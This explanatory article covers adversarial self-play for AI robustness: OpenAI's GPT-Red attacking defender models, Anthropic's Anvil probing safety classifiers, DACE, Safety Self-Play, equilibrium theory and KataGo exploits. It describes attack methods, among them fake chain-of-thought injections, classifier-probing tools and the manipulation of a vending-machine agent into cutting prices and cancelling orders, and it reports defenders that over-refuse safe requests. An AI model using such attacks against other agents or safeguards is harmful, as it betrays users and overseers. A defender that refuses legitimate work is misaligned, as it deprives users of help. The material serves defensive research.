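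Most of the scenarios come from tasks that OpenAI already used to train ordinary skills, such as browsing, reading email, calling a developer's functions and writing code. The program interrupts the task at a chosen point and lets the attacker edit one part of what the defender is about to read. As OpenAI adds training tasks for new skills, it can turn those into attack scenarios too. In some scenarios the attack has to be an image, which GPT-Red makes with an image generator.

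### The self-play loop

Each iteration of training has seven steps:

1. Choose a task, with its conversation and files, and a defender.
2. Choose where the attack will go and what it should achieve, and give the attacker the information it is allowed to have.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender and submit a final attack. Discard the trial runs.
4. Check that the attack and the scenario are valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
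5. Insert the attack and let the defender continue from that point.
6. Work out each side's reward.
7. Update both sides by reinforcement learning.

In step 3, the attacker tests its drafts with a tool called *defender_model*. The attacker saves a draft in a file and gives the tool the file's location. The tool puts the draft into the scenario, runs the defender and returns the result, which can include scores from judge models. The attacker can then edit the draft and try again, or write a program that tests many variants.

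OpenAI measured the tool's value using an attacker with no special training. It compared a series of attempts, each informed by the last, with the same number of independent attempts. The informed attempts broke more scenarios, and their advantage grew with the number of queries.

In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, the attacker writes its prompt without trying it on the defender first. Letting the attacker test drafts brings training closer to the conditions a released model faces.

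The checks in step 4 combine ordinary programs with language models. For example, they can reject an attack that is too long or does not fit the format of the tool response it replaces. An image that replaces a document must preserve the facts the defender needs for the user's task. Without these checks, the attacker could earn rewards for edits that a real attacker could never make. OpenAI says it inspected samples and found the checks highly effective, but this judgement is qualitative, and OpenAI reports no error rate.

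### Rewards that require the defender to finish its task

In the indirect scenarios, the attacker earns its reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. To earn its own reward, the defender has to ignore the attack and complete the user's original task. OpenAI does not publish the exact reward values, so the table uses 1 and 0 for illustration.

| What the defender does | Attacker's reward | Defender's reward |
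|---|---|---|
| **Ignores the attack and finishes the task** | 0 | 1 |
| **Ignores the attack but does not finish the task** | 0 | 0 |
| **Follows the attack, whether or not it finishes the task** | 1 | 0 |

In the second row neither side gains, so the game is not zero-sum. The row also removes the useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe, in which the defender refuses everything. Every scenario contains a legitimate task, and a defender that abandons it whenever something looks suspicious gets no reward.

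With these illustrative numbers, the defender gets the same reward for abandoning a task as for leaking the user's data, although most users would much prefer that it abandon the task. A developer could correct this by giving the defender partial reward when it resists the attack but doesn't finish the task. The attacker also has no incentive to disrupt a task unless disruption is its assigned goal, so the defender may get little practice against attacks meant only to disrupt its work.

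Direct injections are easier to score because a program can check whether the defender broke its instructions, such as to keep a PIN secret or to answer in a fixed format. The rewards for these attacks are often symmetric, with one side winning and the other losing.

A smaller part of the training concerns jailbreaks. The attacker steers a conversation towards help that OpenAI forbids, over one or more turns, and a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful answer possible. The attacker tries to raise this score and the defender tries to lower it. OpenAI rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a change such as a translation, since the reply would give the user no new information. It also rejects conversations that no plausible user would have.

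The jailbreak score measures only harm, so any pressure to stay helpful would have to come from the defender's other training.

### What happened during training

OpenAI studied the dynamics in smaller experiments on direct injections. The defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series, and the attacker was an internal model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new strategy and dipped when the defender learned to resist it. The attacker found simple attacks first and more elaborate ones later.

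OpenAI also saved copies of both models during training and matched attackers from each stage with defenders from each stage. With few exceptions, later attackers did better than earlier ones against every defender, so the attacker had not just adapted to its current opponent and forgotten how to beat the others. When OpenAI trained an attacker against a defender that did not learn, the attacker did well mainly against that defender and was more likely to end up using only a few strategies. The paper describes this last result without showing the data.

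OpenAI also compared self-play with training defenders against two frozen attackers, one of which could use the *defender_model* tool. Self-play improved the defender fastest and made it the most robust to attacks not used in training. However, the frozen attackers were ordinary models instructed to attack but not trained to do so. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the attacker's greater skill and how much from its continued adaptation. To separate the two, OpenAI could have frozen the attacker at the end of self-play and trained a new defender against it.

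In preliminary experiments, self-play against a single defender often led to mode collapse. Adding more defenders helped, especially when they were robust to different types of attack, because no single strategy worked on all of them. In one run, an early GPT-Red trained against nine models. OpenAI then replayed the attacks that had beaten one model against the other eight, and many did not transfer well. The attacker had learned to look for the weaknesses of the particular model it was attacking. All nine defenders were frozen in this run, so the benefit came from their variety and did not require them to learn.

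### The full-scale run

OpenAI trained the final version of GPT-Red on all of the scenarios, starting from the weights of GPT-5.5, its best model at the time. The opponents included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI also mixed in some ordinary training tasks so that GPT-Red would keep following instructions and remain honest.

The run took about as much compute as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 production model. OpenAI calls it the largest documented safety training run, but gives no figure in GPU-hours or operations. Its researchers told MIT Technology Review for *Meet GPT-Red* that they had worked on the model for more than a year.

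The training helped most on difficult targets. OpenAI asked GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 without this training to extract data from a coding agent in ten scenarios not used in the training. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones. GPT-Red also attacked a real agent, built by the company Andon Labs, that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it also for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

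OpenAI credits GPT-Red with discovering a class of injection that it calls the fake chain of thought, in which the attacker's text imitates the defender's reasoning. Another team found a very similar attack at about the same time, as MIT Technology Review reported, and OpenAI's paper now acknowledges this.

### GPT-5.6 was not a player

GPT-5.6 did not take part in this self-play. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red finished its own training before it generated injections to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 learned from those attacks, but GPT-Red's weights did not change in response. Even if GPT-Red and its training opponents had reached an equilibrium, that would not have been direct evidence about GPT-5.6.

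This arrangement resembles the frozen-attacker control in *MAGIC*. OpenAI's experiments with the small defender are therefore only indirect evidence about GPT-5.6. They show that self-play produces better defenders than training against untrained attackers does, but GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from a highly trained attacker.

As with separate adapters, the released model does not contain the attacking skills that OpenAI trained into GPT-Red. The attacker and defender can still influence each other across releases. OpenAI used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. Those models could then serve as opponents for the next attacker. This is the attack-then-patch loop with a trained attacker and a collection of past defenders.

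### How well GPT-5.6 resists attacks

OpenAI ran all the published tests itself. Many are described as held-out, but what OpenAI held out varies by test.

| Test | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-Red's direct injections** | The environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded |
| **Fake chain-of-thought attacks** | The individual attacks | 95.9% resisted |
| **Indirect attacks kept out of training** | Stronger attacks, new datasets or a new domain | Over 50%, and up to 89%, resisted |
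| **Replica of a 2025 indirect injection challenge** | The scenarios | Under 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded |
| **Stored human attacks from the same challenge** | The scenarios and the attackers | All resisted, after correcting one grading error |

The third row covers several test sets. For one of them, OpenAI ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked against a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. OpenAI calls the stronger half in-distribution, although it is harder than a random sample of the attacks would be. OpenAI also held out one dataset from each main type of task, and the entire agentic coding domain.

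Resistance of 50 to 89% on these sets is compatible with a failure rate of 0.05% on direct injections, because the 0.05% averages over everything GPT-Red tried, including many attempts that may have had little chance of success. The harder sets contain attacks chosen for their strength or tasks unlike those in training. OpenAI told MIT Technology Review that GPT-Red's strongest attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-5 and less than 23% of the time against GPT-5.6. For developers, the harder sets are a better guide to how an agent will cope with unfamiliar work.

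In the replicated challenge, GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes this a stronger test than replaying stored prompts. The test also left out the additional safeguards that surround OpenAI's products. However, the figure of under 4% is an average over attempts, while OpenAI's figure of 84% for GPT-Red against the older GPT-5.1 is a share of scenarios, so comparing the two does not show how much the models improved.

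GPT-Red or a related attacker supplied most of the attacks in these tests. Of the six benchmarks for direct injection, only Tensor Trust, which comes from an online game, originated outside OpenAI. GPT-5.6 also did well against the stored human attacks, which suggests that it learned to resist more than the kinds of attacks GPT-Red uses. But those human attacks date from 2025, and no attacker in these tests had trained against GPT-5.6.

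The gains over earlier models are large. GPT-5.1, which was trained to prioritise some instructions over others but not trained against self-play attacks, resisted only 5.2% of the fake chain-of-thought attacks. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 had one-sixth as many failures on its hardest benchmark of direct injections as its best model from four months earlier. OpenAI does not report results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the improvement may come from other changes between releases. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 kept its ordinary capabilities and did not become more robust by refusing legitimate requests, but the announcement gives no figures for either claim.

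The robustness results in OpenAI's paper cover only prompt injection, so they do not show whether GPT-Red helped against jailbreaks. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn attacks. Jessica Ji, who studies AI security at Georgetown University, told MIT Technology Review that the results "look very promising", but she did not run her own tests.

### Anthropic's Anvil

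Anthropic's Anvil, which the company presented in November 2026, also uses a capable model as an attacker. *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes it as a system in which Claude searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. The main targets are classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous ones.

Anthropic's Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, and each session adjusts its requests to the target's replies. Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing reasoning and agent skills, which suggests that Anthropic did not train a model specifically for attacking. If so, Anvil automates red-teaming without self-play, and its attacks improve when Anthropic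 gives it a stronger model or better tools.

Both have a large effect. Success rates were generally higher with more capable Claude models. On 124 cybersecurity tasks, Anvil got past the safeguards in 118, while Anthropic's previous automated system did so in 75 with a similar budget. The older system could rewind a conversation and try again, but it lacked tools for probing the classifiers' scores. The attacker's own safeguards have to be off, however, because when they were on, they blocked up to 97% of sessions, mostly at the first request.

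Anvil also did well without attack training when Anthropic compared it with human testers. Anthropic tested it on eight biosecurity questions against three generations of classifiers. 智东西 reports that Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than the humans in 23 of the 24 combinations and equally severe ones in the other. Claude sorted samples of both sides' attacks into 54 strategies, of which 30 were common to both, 18 appeared only in the human attacks and 6 only in Anvil's.

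Anthropic uses the results to compare and improve its defences. As it updated a set of classifiers meant to stop users from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, the share of stored attacks that they missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%. Anvil, which adapts, could still get through, but the number of requests it needed before half of its sessions succeeded roughly tripled, from 2,631 to 9,003 for Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Fable 5.1. The test with stored attacks therefore showed a much larger improvement than the test with an adaptive attacker.

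In real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% on Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero on Fable 5.1. Anthropic made other improvements to its defences in the same period and does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil.

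## Whether the training reaches an equilibrium

The statement that self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium combines three claims: that an equilibrium exists among the strategies the two models can play, that the training algorithm converges to it, and that a particular run has come close to it. A developer who relies on the safety theorem needs evidence for the third claim. The minimax theorem proves the first for finite zero-sum games in which both sides can mix strategies. It does not provide a training procedure, and the most natural one fails on the two-by-two example.

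### Cycling

When the two sides take turns switching to their best responses, each new attack succeeds 60% or 50% of the time, and each new defence lowers the rate to 20% or 10%. A developer who measures only after each patch would see only the 20% and 10% rates and overestimate the defence. The average over the whole cycle is 35%, which is also the value of the game, so a smoothed training curve would be flat at the equilibrium value even though each defence is vulnerable to an attack that succeeds at least 50% of the time.

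Smaller steps do not solve the problem. If the defender plays R with probability $p$ and the attacker uses role-play with probability $q$, the attack success rate is

$$f(p,q)=0.35-0.8\,(p-0.375)(q-0.5).$$

Suppose both sides take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the defender to lower $f$ and the attacker to raise it. Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by $1+0.64\eta^2$, so their probabilities spiral outwards. With $\eta=0.1$, the distance doubles about every 220 steps until one of the probabilities reaches 0 or 1. With infinitely small steps, the probabilities would circle the equilibrium at a constant distance.

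### Averages and latest models

The two sides can avoid this endless cycle on average by using fictitious play, in which each responds to the other's whole history of choices. But Robinson's theorem covers only the average of each side's choices, not the latest ones.

Suppose the defender starts with R and the attacker starts with role-play, and each side keeps its current choice when both options are equally good. In all four rounds shown in the table, the defender's average use of R is below the optimal 37.5% because of a long run of E.

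| Round | Share of R so far | Worst case of the average mix | Worst case of the latest defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **17** | 17.6% | 42.9% | 50% |
| **63** | 27.0% | 39.2% | 50% |
| **235** | 31.9% | 37.2% | 50% |
| **919** | 34.7% | 36.1% | 50% |

The gap between the average mix and the value of 35% roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. The latest defence never improves, because it is always either R or E.

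The guarantee applies to the average, so a developer who wants it has to deploy that average. The developer can keep every saved defender and pick one at random for each conversation, which takes a lot of resources, or train a single model to imitate the mix, which works only as well as the model imitates it. Averaging weights, as AdvGame does, takes far fewer resources but does not reproduce the mix, so Robinson's theorem does not cover it.

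### What a drift penalty buys

A penalty for moving away from a reference strategy can make the latest strategies converge. With this penalty, the defender in the example minimises $f+\tfrac{\tau}{2}(p-p_0)^2$ and the attacker maximises $f-\tfrac{\tau}{2}(q-q_0)^2$, where $p_0$ and $q_0$ are the reference probabilities and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls both sides inwards, and with small enough steps this pull overcomes the outward spiral. Language model training uses the KL penalty instead of a squared distance, with a similar effect.

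The pair then converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, which generally differs from that of the original game. If both references are even mixes and $\tau=0.8$, the defender plays R 43.75% of the time at this equilibrium, and its worst case is 37.5% instead of 35%. With $\tau=0.2$, the worst case is only 35.3%, but the pair converges about a quarter as fast.

The developer can remove the shift by making each solution the new reference and solving the game again. In the example with $\tau=0.8$, every restart brings the pair about 29% closer to the true equilibrium. DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, builds on this idea. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) mentions it as a way to approximate equilibria in very large games.

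Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both penalise drift from the starting model, which probably steadies their training but also keeps the attacker close to that model. Outside attackers face no such penalty, so even a fully converged attacker-defender pair is stable only against attackers that stay close to the starting model.

### Why neural networks fall outside these theorems

The convergence proofs require a payoff that is convex (bowl-shaped or flat) for the side that minimises it and concave (dome-shaped or flat) for the side that maximises it. The two-by-two game meets this condition because the attack success rate changes in a straight line as either side changes its probabilities.

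Training adjusts a network's weights, not its mixing probabilities, and the payoff can lose this convex-concave shape with even a single weight. Suppose the defender sets $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and learns $\theta$. The success rate of encoded text, $20+40p$ per cent, is then an S-shaped function of $\theta$, which is neither convex nor concave. Each side has billions of weights, and nobody expects the payoff to be convex in one side's weights and concave in the other's.

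Researchers therefore study a weaker goal, an approximate stationary point. If $x$ and $y$ are the two sides' parameters, the conditions are

$$-\nabla_x f(x,y)^{\top}(x'-x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla_y f(x,y)^{\top}(y'-y)\le\varepsilon$$

for all permitted $x'$ and $y'$. To a first approximation, neither side can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its parameters. When a single model minimises a smooth loss, gradient descent finds such a point with a number of gradient evaluations proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, even if the loss is not convex.

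The problem is much harder with two opposed players. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis showed in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020) that any algorithm may need exponentially many evaluations, but their proof required joint constraints, where one player's choice limits the other's. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extends the hardness to bilinear payoffs, the kind in the two-by-two game, when the joint constraints differ between the players. In red-teaming, the attacker's weights do not restrict the defender's, so these results left open whether training two networks is hard in the same way.

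Bernasconi and Castiglioni proved in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) that finding a stationary point is PPAD-hard even when the players choose independently. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and it includes finding a Nash equilibrium in general finite games. No one knows a fast algorithm for its hardest problems, but no one has proved that none exists. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues then obtained a result that doesn't depend on that assumption. They showed in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) that finding a stationary point can require a number of evaluations of the payoff and its gradient that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even with unlimited computation between evaluations.

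Earlier hardness proofs for general-sum games made one player imitate the other. This does not work in a zero-sum game, because if one player gains by copying, the other gains by not being copied. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build a payoff that encodes a logic circuit in the distances between the two players' variables. At any stationary point, either the distances correctly solve the circuit, or some of the variables that should be far apart are close together and solve a second hard problem encoded in the payoff. They connect the result to cycling, noting that gradient descent on a single loss lowers that loss as training proceeds, while two opposed learners have no such measure of progress.

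These worst-case results use specially constructed payoffs, and the games that language models play may be easier. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that gradient training will succeed, but individual runs may still do well. Even if training reaches a stationary point, that point may not be an equilibrium. For example, an attacker that writes only in English may gain nothing from any small change to its weights, yet gain a lot by switching to another language.

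### Testing a finished defender

Without a proof of convergence, a developer can still test the defender by freezing it and training a new attacker against it. If the new attacker succeeds at a rate $a$, the defender's worst case is at least $a$, and its exploitability is at least $a-v$, where $v$ is the value of the game. The true values can be higher. Against defence R, for example, an attacker that learned only role-play would succeed 10% of the time, while the worst case is 60%.

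Flat reward curves are weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium. Rewards also level off when the attacker is stuck, when both sides improve at the same speed, or when averaging hides a cycle. Playing saved attackers against saved defenders, as OpenAI did with its small models, can expose a cycle, but it tests only the attacks that training found.

For a convincing test, researchers would need to train a new attacker against the finished defender with plenty of compute, repeat the training from several starting points, and report how the attacker's success rate grows with compute. The new attacks on Self-RedTeam's models were a step in this direction, but they came from fixed search methods rather than trained attackers.

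### What happened in Go

Go provides the clearest measurements of this kind. KataGo, a superhuman open-source program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Earlier researchers trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, although the attacker loses to amateur humans. Its strategy, called a cyclic attack, is to trick KataGo into building a ring of stones that the attacker can capture.

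Go also has a known value, which is rare. If the players draw lots for colours, the game is symmetric, so a perfect player wins at least half the time. The 97% win rate against KataGo therefore means that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points.

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of fixing the weakness. The first was already in use, as KataGo's developer had added cyclic positions to its self-play training. For the second, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training a defender and an attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they trained a program that used a vision transformer, a different network design. The table shows how often attackers won. Visits measure how much the defending program searches before each move, and KataGo is superhuman at about 64 visits or more.

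| Defending program | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, 2022** | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | New non-cyclic attack | 512 | 91% |
| **KataGo, December 2023** | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| **KataGo, May 2024** | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| **After nine rounds** | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
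| **After nine rounds** | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| **After nine rounds** | Same new attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| **Vision transformer** | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine-round experiment is the closest to red-team training. The final defender beat all the attackers from earlier rounds, so comparing saved models would have shown steady progress. But the new attacker, which had never played the intermediate defenders, won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender.

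The training made the program harder to exploit. The same attacker won only 4% of games when the defender searched more, and training the attacker further did not help. By the symmetry argument, a win rate below 50% does not prove that the defender is exploitable. The last attacker's 42% win rate is still striking, because it otherwise plays very weakly and wins only by causing blunders that a human would avoid.

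Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute. The bottleneck was finding new attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same cyclic idea, so the defender had learned particular shapes but not the general rule. The vision transformer's failure suggests that the original network design did not cause the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play did, since an opponent that evaluates positions the same way is unlikely to explore those that both sides misjudge.

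Language models differ from Go programs in ways that could help or hurt self-play training. Their attackers can draw on many known tactics, whereas the Go attackers had to discover theirs. But a chat model has to withstand almost any text, while a Go program faces only a few hundred legal moves each turn. The chat model also has to stay useful, which Go doesn't require. The Go results show that a defender can be very strong in self-play and still lose to a weak opponent that took little compute to train, but they don't measure how exploitable a given chat model is.

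### Collapse and forgetting in DACE

*DACE* aims to correct two ways in which training departs from the path to an equilibrium. It defines both so that a developer can measure them. The first measure sorts attacks into a grid $\mathcal{B}$ of 12 types of harm and 10 styles, giving 120 cells. If $H(p)$ is the entropy of the attacker's distribution over the cells, attack strategy collapse means that

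$$\frac{H(p)}{\log|\mathcal{B}|}<\tau_{\text{collapse}},$$

with most of the attacks in a few cells. The ratio is 1 if the attacker uses every cell equally and 0 if it uses only one.

Adversarial forgetting concerns the attacks that succeeded at an earlier step $t_0$. It occurs when these attacks work better on average against the defender at a later step $t$, so that

$$F(t_0,t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)-\mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big]$$

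exceeds a tolerance. $\mathrm{ASR}_t(x)$ is the chance that attack $x$ succeeds against the defender at step $t$.

To prevent collapse, the program gives the attacker a bonus for adding variety to an archive of successful attacks. Let $\Delta H(x)$ be the increase in the archive's entropy from adding attack $x$. The bonus is

$$R_{\text{div}}(x)=\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\Delta H(x)}{\max_{b\in\mathcal{B}}\Delta H(b)}\Big),$$

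apart from a small constant in the denominator. An attack in the emptiest cell earns 1, and one in an overused cell earns nothing. Dividing by the largest possible increase stops the bonus from fading as the archive grows. Unsuccessful attacks earn half the bonus.

To prevent forgetting, the defender trains on a mixture of new and archived attacks. If an archived attack has produced $s$ unsafe and $f$ safe replies, its estimated success rate is $(1+s)/(2+s+f)$. The program shrinks both counts each round because old evidence becomes less reliable as the defender changes. It then randomly draws a plausible success rate for each attack and replays the attacks with the highest draws, so dangerous attacks return often and uncertain ones are tested again. This resembles fictitious play on the defender's side, but it gives more weight to attacks that still work, and a stored prompt cannot adapt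 as a saved attacker can.

The next table shows the results of removing each mechanism on Qwen2.5-7B. The middle columns give the success rate of attacks archived around each step and replayed against the final defender.

| | Grid cells filled | Attacks from step 100 | Attacks from step 200 | Attacks from step 300 | WildJailbreak attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 100% | 7.3% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 6.8% |
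| **No diversity bonus** | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 15.0% |
| **No replay** | 99.1% | 24.5% | 20.1% | 12.8% | 16.0% |

Each mechanism mainly improved the measure it was designed for. But the replay figures are final success rates, while forgetting is defined by a change in success rate. The archived attacks had all succeeded at least once, so many probably worked less well by the end of training, even without replay. Without replay, old attacks succeeded about twice as often as recent ones, which is a stronger sign of forgetting. Each version also built its own archive, so the rows do not cover the same attacks.

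The evidence on variety is also mixed. In the last 15 training steps, the attacker used 88% of the cells, compared with 46% for *MAGIC*'s attacker. But their entropies were nearly the same, at 3.46 and 3.38 (equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells), so the extra cells evidently contained few attacks. Attacks in the archive were spread much more evenly across the cells than the attacker's current output.

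### How close DACE comes

*DACE* reports that WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Qwen2.5-7B trained with its method, compared with 19.8% for *MAGIC* and 70.1% for the original model. The *DACE*-trained model still answered 99.4% of harmless prompts that look like attacks. Over three training runs, attack success averaged 6.9% for *DACE* (standard deviation 0.7 points) and 19.7% for *MAGIC* (1.6 points), so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

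The choice of judge matters more, because these figures come from Qwen3Guard, which also supplied the training reward. The attack success rate against the *DACE* defender was 25.7% according to both WildGuard and GPT-4o. The rate against *MAGIC*'s defender was 46.7% according to WildGuard but 26.2% according to GPT-4o, so *DACE*'s large advantage on this benchmark almost disappears when GPT-4o is the judge. The *DACE* defender did better in 22 of 24 comparisons across both judges, but the paper acknowledges that its near-zero rates do not hold under independent judges.

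Matches between saved models showed no cycle, since later attackers did better against every saved defender and later defenders did better against every saved attacker. When attackers and defenders from the same round met, attacks succeeded at most 3.4% of the time. But AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attacker not used in training, succeeded 42.8% of the time when GPT-4o judged the responses, compared with 12.2% for the same requests without any disguise. The defender was therefore still far from the worst-case safety that the theorem guarantees, although it rarely lost to its own attacker.

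### Replaying failures in Safety Self-Play

Replay also appears in Safety Self-Play, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, released in January. One model plays both roles, and a judge scores each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance). The rewards are

$$r_{\text{att}}=\frac{\text{score}-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{def}}=\frac{5-\text{score}}{4}.$$

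They always add up to 1, which makes the game equivalent to a zero-sum one.

The program keeps two pools of failures. One contains harmful goals for which the attacker failed to write a working attack, and the other contains attacks that the defender failed to resist. It replays the items with the highest values of

$$(1-\bar r_i)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i+1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is how often the program has replayed it, $N$ is the size of the pool and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours difficult items, and the second favours those that the program has rarely revisited. An item leaves the pool once its latest reward reaches a threshold, so a single lucky refusal can remove a dangerous attack. In *DACE*, one safe reply is not enough to remove a new entry.

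The average success rate of six types of attack on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 77.7% for the original model to 5.1% with self-play alone and 2.0% with replay, so most of the improvement came without replay. Replay also adds examples to each training batch, so the additional training may explain part of its benefit. The formula for choosing items did not always help. On Mistral, for example, three of the six attacks succeeded slightly less often without it. The results for Vicuna are also inconsistent. For the same attack on the full method, the paper reports a success rate of 5.1% in one table and 10.1% in another.

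Wang and colleagues did not test whether old attacks became effective again during training, so their results do not show that replay helped by preventing forgetting. They trained only on harmful goals, so a model could earn the highest reward by refusing everything. The trained Qwen model refused 25.3% of safe requests in OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal. Four other defences had higher refusal rates, but they do not report the rate for the original model.

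### Guarantees for each type of game

The table lists what the theorems guarantee. It includes the case where only one side has a non-convex problem, for which Bernasconi and colleagues cite efficient methods.

| Game | Method | Guarantee | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finite, zero-sum** | Fictitious play | The averages approach an equilibrium | The latest strategies may cycle |
| **Finite, zero-sum** | Double oracle with exact best responses | Reaches an equilibrium | May take exponentially many rounds |
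| **Zero-sum with a drift penalty, convex for the minimiser and concave for the maximiser** | Small gradient steps | The latest strategies converge | The penalty shifts the equilibrium |
| **Finite, general-sum** | Fictitious play | An equilibrium exists | Even the averages may cycle |
| **Zero-sum, non-convex for one side only** | Suitable gradient methods | Finds a local solution efficiently | The solution may be only local |
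| **Zero-sum, non-convex for the minimiser and non-concave for the maximiser** | Any method using payoffs and gradients | A stationary point exists | Finding one may take exponentially many evaluations |

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and Safety Self-Play train neural networks in both roles, so the last row describes them best. AdvGame, GPT-Red and DACE also use rewards that are not zero-sum, so even that row does not cover them. GRTS follows the double oracle method but does not compute exact best responses.

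Training a new attacker against a frozen defender is easier than finding an equilibrium, because only one side is learning. Gradient methods can find a stationary point efficiently under standard smoothness assumptions, although a better attack strategy may still exist. A developer can therefore look for weaknesses in a finished defender without first finding an equilibrium.

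## Self-play compared with human red-teamers and their imitation

A developer who trains a new attacker against a finished defender learns only about the attacks that such training can find. People find attacks in other ways. They can attack the current model, read its replies and change their approach. The developer can also record their attacks and train a model to write similar ones. This model can produce any number of attacks, but it learns only from what people did when the recordings were made. A self-play attacker needs no recordings because it learns from what works against the defender, and its attacks need not resemble what a person would write.

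### Collecting and imitating human attacks

Ganguli and colleagues gathered 38,961 attacks from crowdworkers in 2022. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Zou, Lin and colleagues, describes a much larger collection of 1.8 million prompt injections from a one-month contest against agents built on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the injections made an agent break its policies.

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a later contest, run by the AI security company Gray Swan in late 2025. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people competed for $40,000 over three weeks. Each scenario specified where the injection would go and what harmful action the agent had to be made to take. In most scenarios the agent's final reply also had to hide what had happened. Participants could see how the agent responded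 and revise an attack before submitting it for judging, and they made about four attempts per submission. They made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times.

A developer can imitate attacks like these with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, using the attacker's goal as the prompt and the human attack as the desired reply. The model learns to use each type of attack about as often as it appears in the data, even if that type no longer works. WildTeaming (2024), which produced the WildJailbreak dataset, imitated tactics instead of whole attacks. It collected jailbreak tactics from real conversations between users and chatbots and used a language model to combine them into new attacks. By contrast, the attacker that Perez and colleagues trained in 2022 needed no record of human attacks.

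If the developer records only successful attacks, the data also reflect the weaknesses of the models that people attacked. Suppose people attack defence E from the two-by-two example and try role-play and encoded text equally often. Role-play succeeds 50% of the time and encoded text 20%, so role-play makes up $50/(50+20)=71\%$ of the recorded successes. A model trained on this record would produce more role-play than encoded text, although people tried both equally often and the next defence may have a different weakness.

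The contest data are uneven in the same way. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks by sampling up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Of these, 344 had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, and only 44 had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant. Those 44 attacks worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Attacks that had beaten the open model Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker that imitated the whole benchmark would therefore learn mostly from attacks on weaker models and see few of the examples most useful against a strong one.

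The attacks collected in a large contest may also reflect the habits of a few people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and in four of the groups one person had written every attack. The largest group worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios. Mode collapse is usually a problem with trained attackers, but human contestants also have good reason to reuse a template that works.

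### The trade-off in the two-by-two example

Even a perfect imitation of human attackers can lead to a fragile defence. Suppose people use role-play in 90% of their attacks and encoded text in the other 10%. Defence R then fails

$$0.9\times 10\%+0.1\times 60\%=15\%$$

of the time, and defence E fails 47% of the time. A developer who trains on human attacks, or on accurate imitations of them, will choose R. An attacker who adapts to R will use only encoded text and succeed 60% of the time. The equilibrium mix, with R in 37.5% of conversations, fails 35% of the time against either opponent.

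| Defence | Failure against human attacks | Failure against an adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
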